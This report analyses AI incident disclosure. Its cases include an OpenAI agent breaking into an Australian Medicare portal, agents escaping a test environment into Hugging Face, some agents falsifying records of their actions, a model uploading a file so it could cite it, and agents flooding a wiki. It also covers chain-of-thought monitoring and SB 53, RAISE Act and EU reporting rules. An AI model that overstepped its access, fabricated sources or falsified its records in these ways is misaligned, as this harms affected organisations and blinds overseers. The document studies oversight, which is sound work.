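OpenAI attributed the delay in telling Australia to "validating and investigating the facts", according to IT Pro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some delay may be reasonable, because a false report would waste a foreign government's time and a vague one may not help it find the weakness. OpenAI said it had wanted to give the agencies a detailed account after finishing its investigation. It later conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian's reporting and OpenAI's statement.

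The concession is hard to avoid, because OpenAI had done exactly that in July. It told Hugging Face of its suspicions on the day they arose and published preliminary findings the next day. By then, Hugging Face had already made the break-in public, whereas nobody outside OpenAI knew about the Medicare incident. After 29 days of checking, OpenAI sent Services Australia a five-paragraph email offering a briefing and supporting evidence.

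OpenAI sent the email to an address where the public can report security flaws. That would be the right place for an ordinary flaw, but the news that a company's AI agent had broken into a government website also concerned people who would never read that inbox, including those who had to decide whether it was a crime. Albanese called both the delay and the way OpenAI reported the break-in unacceptable. Bot Mutiny reports that Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said Altman had not mentioned the incident. That does not establish whether Altman knew of it.

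### Nine days inside the government

The daily inbox check accounts for only a day and a half of the nine days. A weekend followed, then two working days in which staff tested and confirmed the weakness. On 15 September Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency. The news took about four more days to reach the Prime Minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

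Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, 12 days after OpenAI had offered to brief it. Its staff seem to have treated the email as a report of a software flaw, which is normally checked before it is escalated. They could have told the national officials on 11 September that OpenAI had reported a break-in and that nobody had yet confirmed it. Staff can pass on a warning before they finish checking it if they state plainly that it is unconfirmed. Services Australia succeeded the department that ran Robodebt, but in this case its staff did pass the warning on, though slowly.

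The tabled messages show that government staff also worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. Albanese set up a taskforce to investigate the incident, consider whether anyone had committed an offence and review how the government handles AI-related cyber incidents. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer, better-protected government site.

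### The wiki incident and the role of lawyers

In early September, outside researchers reported an incident that OpenAI had known about but not disclosed. Its agents had written about 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, so the evidence had been on a public website since the spring.

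OpenAI said it had not disclosed the episode because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. As with the "major" rating for Boeing's software, who was told depended on how the problem was classified. A break-in went to the security team, which had an established procedure for telling those affected. Agents that took over a neglected wiki looked more like a research finding, and nobody had set a deadline for publishing research findings. OpenAI argued that the industry had no clear standard for such reports, although it had signed a European code of practice with deadlines for some of them.

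Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known of the wiki posts for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company's legal team had discouraged an investigation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The denial was about the wiki, not Medicare.

Lawyers took part in the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI called outside lawyers, and experts hired to assist them, "key partners" in its response. Companies often hire investigators through lawyers, partly because this can protect the findings from disclosure in court. The lawyers' involvement is a reason to ask which findings the published report leaves out, though it does not show that they delayed anything, and OpenAI published a good deal.

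### Changes to monitoring and incident response

OpenAI has extended its monitoring of chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. It aims to cover every agent that can use tools, including those in training and tests. When the monitoring software finds something worrying, OpenAI wants security and research staff to hear about it within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour.

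The most useful change may be that staff are now expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. On 27 June, the test continued because the staff on call saw no need to stop it. OpenAI is also building tools to shut down a whole type of test at once, and a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the page.

The new incident plan is meant to state which behaviours staff must escalate, who must take part in the response and who decides whether to pause a test or notify an outside organisation. The behaviours to escalate include unauthorised coordination between agents. Under that rule, the responders on 27 June would have had to report the message board even if they thought it harmless. Much of the plan was still in development when OpenAI published it in August.

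OpenAI says its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company tested its own system on an incident the designers had already studied. The test does not show how well the system would detect an unfamiliar kind of break-in, such as the one at Medicare, or how many false alarms staff would receive. Staff who are woken by false alarms every night may start to dismiss alerts quickly.

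### The disclosure framework

On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee can flag a case, and safety and alignment staff then investigate it and decide whether to publish it. This gives a team like the one that saw the message board in May a place to report what it sees.

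Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks.

| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Large investigation, including cases that may require notifying outsiders | No fixed timetable |

The most serious cases therefore have no deadline. OpenAI said the Hugging Face case would have been a large investigation, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The Medicare case would probably have been one too, because it affected an outside organisation. If the Medicare case had counted as a minor investigation and the time limit had run from 12 August, OpenAI would have aimed to publish by 28 August, almost two weeks before it emailed Services Australia.

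A company can privately tell a system's owner about a weakness at once, even if a complicated case takes longer to understand and publishing details before the repair could help attackers. A short deadline for this first warning, with no fixed date for the full account, would meet both concerns.

OpenAI published six reports with the framework. One describes an incident from October 2025, in which a model that could not find a source for its answer uploaded a file to the internet and cited that, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The public learned of it 11 months later. OpenAI warned that the six cases were not a complete list and could not be used to estimate how often such behaviour occurs. For that, readers would need to know how many runs OpenAI checked and how many cases it found.

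Medicare was not among the six, although OpenAI had emailed Services Australia six days earlier. The public learned of it from Albanese on 24 September. OpenAI may have been right to let the affected government speak first, as officials in Canberra wanted. But as a result, the first weeks provide little evidence that the framework speeds up the disclosure of serious incidents.

### Other laboratories

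Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents within days of OpenAI's July announcement. Both said their models had reached outside networks during internal tests, in cases that seemed smaller than OpenAI's, according to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*. The Indian Express notes that both companies and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported their incidents months after they happened. The timing suggests OpenAI's announcement prompted at least some of them to search their logs or publish what they already knew. Anthropic brought in METR to help it understand what had gone wrong.

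Google's incidents became public differently, through a study METR published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information. The study documented 44 cases in which agents had acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The total alone does not show how many involved Google. But METR gathered the cases from all four companies at once, without waiting for an outsider to discover a break-in.

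A company that has announced no incidents may have safer agents or may not have looked for incidents, so comparing companies by the number they have announced would be unfair to those that search hardest. Suhas Subramanyam, a member of the US Congress, told The Indian Express that he believed the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented but could not be sure, because companies report such incidents voluntarily.

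METR wants AI companies to log every incident systematically and let independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, the investigation of the worst ones. Those researchers would be able to run the models involved and examine the training data. At OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues had six days, and their assignment did not cover the incidents in training.

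## Rules on listing AI systems and reporting incidents

OpenAI largely decided which incidents involving its agents to make public, and when. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now limit that choice for AI companies. Governments have also started to list the AI systems they use, since nobody can ask how well a system works without knowing that it exists.

### The US government's list of its own AI

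Every year, US federal agencies must publish a list of the ways they use AI. The Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House, then combines the lists into one. An executive order from the last days of Donald Trump's first term created this requirement, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022, according to FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way*.

The 2025 edition lists 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of these, about half, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The list also includes earlier-stage and retired systems.

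GovExec reported that disclosed government AI uses had increased 105% since 2024, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* put the increase at nearly 70%. Both calculations are correct, but GovExec's starts from a 2024 total of 1,757 uses and FedScoop's is consistent with a total of 2,133.

Neither rate measures how much the government's use of AI has grown. NASA's list grew from 18 uses to 425, which accounts for more than a quarter of the increase in the total from 2,133. Yet a spokeswoman told FedScoop that NASA's actual use had not changed much. The agency had started to include research projects it had previously left out.

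The inventory omits the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies, secret national security uses, and research that agencies don't intend to turn into a working tool. Defense alone had 378 uses in February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* says the inventories also don't cover AI introduced through DOGE, the cost-cutting unit Trump created in 2025. The combined lists for 2023 and 2024 lacked a permanent number for each use, so a reader who can't find a 2023 entry in the 2024 list can't tell whether the agency stopped using the system or renamed it.

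### The Small Business Administration's missing inventory

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which helps small firms borrow, did not publish an AI inventory until March 2026. It had been using machine learning since at least 2021 to prevent fraud in pandemic loan programmes, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*.

Collins (2026) explains in *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases* that SBA's reasons for not reporting its AI uses changed over time. From 2021 to 2023, officials believed they had nothing to report. In 2024, they kept an internal list of 21 uses but did not publish it, citing missing documentation and staff turnover. By March 2025, each of those uses had been paused or ended, or had never gone into operation.

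In the public inventory, all those years looked the same, and the SBA appeared to use no AI. Senator Joni Ernst wrote to the agency about the omission in 2024, noting that its officials had publicly acknowledged using AI to detect fraud. Anyone can do the same check by comparing an agency's inventory with its announcements.

The Government Accountability Office recommended that the SBA define who is responsible for reporting, and the SBA agreed. In September 2026 the SBA's inspector general called for more changes, including an AI governance board and better classification of high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

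### High-impact uses

"High-impact" is the federal government's label for uses of AI that need stricter controls. An agency must follow minimum risk-management practices to operate such a system. The Trump administration introduced the label in place of a similar Biden-era category for uses that affect people's rights or safety.

FedScoop found that agencies differed widely in how many high-impact uses they disclosed. Some of this difference is natural, because a space agency and a welfare agency do different work. But agencies classify their own systems, so the people who would have to do the extra work for a high-impact system also help decide whether it counts as one. Boeing's engineers were in a similar position when they rated the hazards of their own software.

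Outsiders may learn little even from a complete entry. Auditors found in February 2026 that the Department of Homeland Security's inventory contained the required information. But the entries give little detail about how well the department's immigration enforcement tools perform, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). People can use the inventory to see which systems to ask about, but to learn about a system's errors they would need something closer to the source attributes that US hospitals are about to lose.

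A list of AI systems can also miss harmful software that involves no AI. Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is broader. Under it, central government departments add records to a public register for algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or interact directly with the public. Robodebt's averaging rule could meet those criteria.

California has a list of high-risk automated decision systems at state agencies, including systems that are only proposed, according to the summary at the start of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Listing a system at the proposal stage could help most in a case like Robodebt, where the legal warning came before the scheme began.

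### Three sets of incident rules

Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) mainly covers companies that develop the most powerful AI models. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

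The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out how companies that sign it will do this, though companies that don't sign may comply in a different way. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

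| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| What companies must report | Death or injury from loss of control or from unauthorised access to a model's weights; harm from a catastrophe; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | The same | Deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches |
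| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 days for a cyberattack |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Required content | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use | The same | The dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model and its role, the company's response, and what it recommends authorities do |

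A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it works. Both states define a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) repeats this definition almost word for word, but New York changed when the reporting period begins. In California the 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, so a company that is still checking its facts can argue that the period has not begun. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Companies that sign the European code must also report if they suspect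 with reasonable likelihood that their model was involved.

The European code requires much more after the first report than California or New York does. While an incident remains unresolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks, and it must send a final report with the root cause within 60 days of resolving it. If the company doesn't yet have some of the required information, it must say so in the report. That note serves the same purpose as the "not assessed" mark on the Joint Staff's status charts. Developers in California and New York may amend a report when they learn more, but they don't have to.

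None of the three sets of rules requires the company to report when it discovered the incident. Unless the company volunteers this date or the regulator asks for it, a regulator that receives a report in late August about an incident in June cannot tell whether the delay was in detecting the incident or in reporting it, or whether the company met the deadline.

Article 73 of the AI Act separately requires providers of AI systems classed as high-risk to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it (artificialintelligenceact.eu). One purpose is to let authorities take corrective measures in time, according to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025). An amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, according to National Law Review.

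### Internal tests and anonymous warnings

Both of OpenAI's best-known incidents of 2026 happened during internal tests. SB 53 covers internal use in separate reports. Large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. In New York, the state's office must agree to the schedule.

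These summaries could alert officials to a growing problem before any incident meets the definition. But they cover only catastrophic risk, and they summarize the company's own assessments. The message board that OpenAI's staff saw in May and June would have appeared in a summary only if someone had included it in a risk assessment.

SB 53 also requires large developers to give certain employees a way to raise concerns anonymously. These employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that the company has broken the law. The company must update the employee who raised a concern every month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the concerns and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

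That would address part of the problem at Boeing, where managers decided what directors heard. An employee's concern now has to reach the board even if the manager responsible considers it harmless. The law also protects these employees if, with reasonable cause, they go to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority.

The channel is open only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a programmer in another department who notices something odd might not qualify. The channel also depends on someone being worried. The OpenAI staff who saw no need to stop the test on 27 June presumably would not have reported a danger of catastrophe.

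### The Medicare break-in under these rules

OpenAI had recorded the break-in at Australia's Medicare statistics portal by 12 August 2026. It emailed the agency responsible for the portal on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. The table shows what would have happened if each deadline had applied and had run from 12 August.

| Rule | Deadline | Days before OpenAI's actual email | Days after the break-in |
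|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | 15 August | 26 | 57 |
| EU code, 5 days for a cyberattack | 17 August | 24 | 59 |
| California, 15 days | 27 August | 14 | 69 |

Any of these deadlines would have shortened the delay considerably, but none would have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI did not know about the break-in. Searching the logs earlier could have saved more time than a stricter deadline. A company that searched its logs every week, and caught the break-in that way, could take the full 15 days California allows and still report within 22 days of the break-in.

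Every reporting deadline starts when a company learns of or suspects an incident, so a company that never looks for incidents will have few to report. The European code commits companies to monitor their models, to check police reports, news, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easier for outsiders to report incidents. Under SB 53, a large developer has to publish how it identifies critical safety incidents, and California can fine it for not doing what it described. An official could therefore ask a company how often it searches its logs and whether it has kept to that schedule.

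All of this assumes that the Medicare break-in was reportable, but it probably was not under California's law, which was already in force, or under New York's. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The only other reportable category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Nothing OpenAI or the Australian government has published suggests that this agent did so, let alone in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

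The European code is more likely to cover the break-in, because its list of serious cybersecurity breaches includes cyberattacks and its reporting commitment applies throughout a model's life. But the breach has to be serious, and this one appears to have done little harm. It is also unclear how far a European duty extends to a break-in at an Australian website.

The Hugging Face attack is a harder case under the two state laws. No injuries are known there either, but the agents escaped from a closed environment, and outside investigators found that some had falsified records of their actions. The falsification would be reportable as deception only if it helped the agents subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring and materially increased the risk of catastrophe. The laws also exclude deception in a test designed to elicit it, but the agents were in a hacking test, which may not count as one.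 OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably dispute several of these points.

Even a timely report on the Medicare case would have gone to people who could not repair the portal. California officials may pass a report to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but foreign governments are not on the list. New York's office may send one to "other governmental entities", which could include foreign governments, but it doesn't have to. None of the three sets of incident rules requires a company whose model has attacked an organisation to notify that organisation, though data breach laws sometimes do. A duty to warn the portal's owner within three days would have helped Services Australia more than any of the deadlines in the table.

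### What companies disclose now

Companies listed on US stock exchanges already have to tell investors about important risks. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) analyzes more than 30,000 filings from over 7,000 companies. It reports that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, but that many of the statements were generic or gave few details of what the company was doing about the risk. A company can warn every year that its AI might make mistakes without reporting any it has made.

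*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the US securities regulator define which AI incidents investors need to hear about. Its examples include systematic model failures, major outages and errors that a company has to correct for many customers. This would help investors, but it would cover only incidents that matter to the company's finances. A break-in at a foreign government's website might go unreported because it might cost the company almost nothing.

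Manifold Security, which sells protection for AI systems, has compiled a list of publicly reported incidents in which AI agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. It found 59 between July 2025 and September 2026, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026).

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median time from the first harmful action to disclosure | 70 days |
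| Disclosures that fully explained the root cause | 24% |
| Disclosures that gave the exact model and version of the agents | 12% |

Manifold has a commercial reason to emphasise poor disclosure, but it counts public statements, which other researchers can check. The 70-day figure includes both the time companies took to notice an incident and the time they took to announce it. By the same measure, the Medicare case took 97 days, ending when the Australian Prime Minister announced it on 24 September.

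The true median is probably longer, because a list of public incidents omits those that companies have not yet disclosed. Suppose ten incidents happen in August, and companies disclose five of them after 30 days and five after 200. Someone who compiles a list in October will find only the first five and conclude that disclosure takes 30 days. As companies search old logs and publish what they find, the median in Manifold's list may rise even if companies are reporting new incidents faster.

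Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity-checking company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days "might as well be two years", but accepted that the right delay depends partly on how long a company needs to fix the weakness. Jack Nelson, security chief at the software company Ivanti, pointed to the public catalogue of software flaws as an imperfect model. He also said a company may need to contact the software's users before it tells the public.

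### Arguments over broader duties

The definitions in California and New York are narrow, and the Medicare case is a good argument for widening them. One drawback of broader duties is the number of reports they could produce. Suppose a law required a report whenever an agent entered a website without permission, and companies filed 1,000 reports a week. If each report took two hours to review, the agency would need 50 full-time reviewers. With only five, it would read one report in ten, and an important report could easily go unread at the agency, just as it could in a company's log.

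Asking for less detail about minor incidents is part of the answer. The European code already matches the detail in a report to the severity of the incident and lets companies cover several similar incidents in one report. A regulator could go further and accept a monthly list with one line for each minor incident, along with the number of runs the company had searched. Reviewers could then look for patterns without reading a thousand full reports.

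Collecting only serious incidents also discards weak warnings that might justify action when someone puts them together. The code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Companies have to report data on near misses only as part of a report on a serious incident, and only if the two seem connected. The AI Office would not learn through these reports about a near miss with no serious incident after it, although a warning would be most useful before a serious incident happens.

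In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue for a system like those in healthcare and transport, where people report harmful events after a product is in use. They reason that many AI risks depend on how and where people use a model, so tests before release may not reveal them. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends a mixed system in which some reports are compulsory and an independent body receives them. That body could compare reports from several companies, which no company can do with only its own logs.

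Companies may also fear that a report will help someone sue or fine them. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission does not consider reporting a serious incident an admission of wrongdoing. The law firm compares this with European data-breach rules, under which a report doesn't automatically lead to a penalty, but notes that the principle is untested for AI. Companies' lawyers would still have good reason to be careful, because a report can be damaging evidence even if it isn't an admission.

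Legal caution can also favour reporting. When disclosure is voluntary, a lawyer can usually find a reason to wait for more facts. A deadline makes waiting a legal risk too, and the size of that risk depends on the penalty. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company big enough to face the fine. A company might well decide that a report would cost it more than the fine.

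The third objection is that reports can expose trade secrets or reveal unrepaired weaknesses to attackers. To address this, California exempted incident reports from its public records law and restricted access to the reports on internal use. New York did much the same. Secrecy may make companies more willing to report candidly, but other developers can't learn from the details and researchers can't check how well officials respond.

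The public will instead receive annual reports with "anonymized and aggregated information", starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. The threshold is so high that few incidents, or none, may qualify in a year. If California reports three, readers may not learn whether three companies had one each or one company had all three. Officials could publish more once a company has fixed the weakness, since the information would then be much less likely to help attackers.

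In New York, a state office must publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, and it can fine developers $1,000 a day for not filing, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). The office may also consider further reporting and publication requirements, including information after an incident, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026). It could use that power to require companies to report the date they first learned of each incident.
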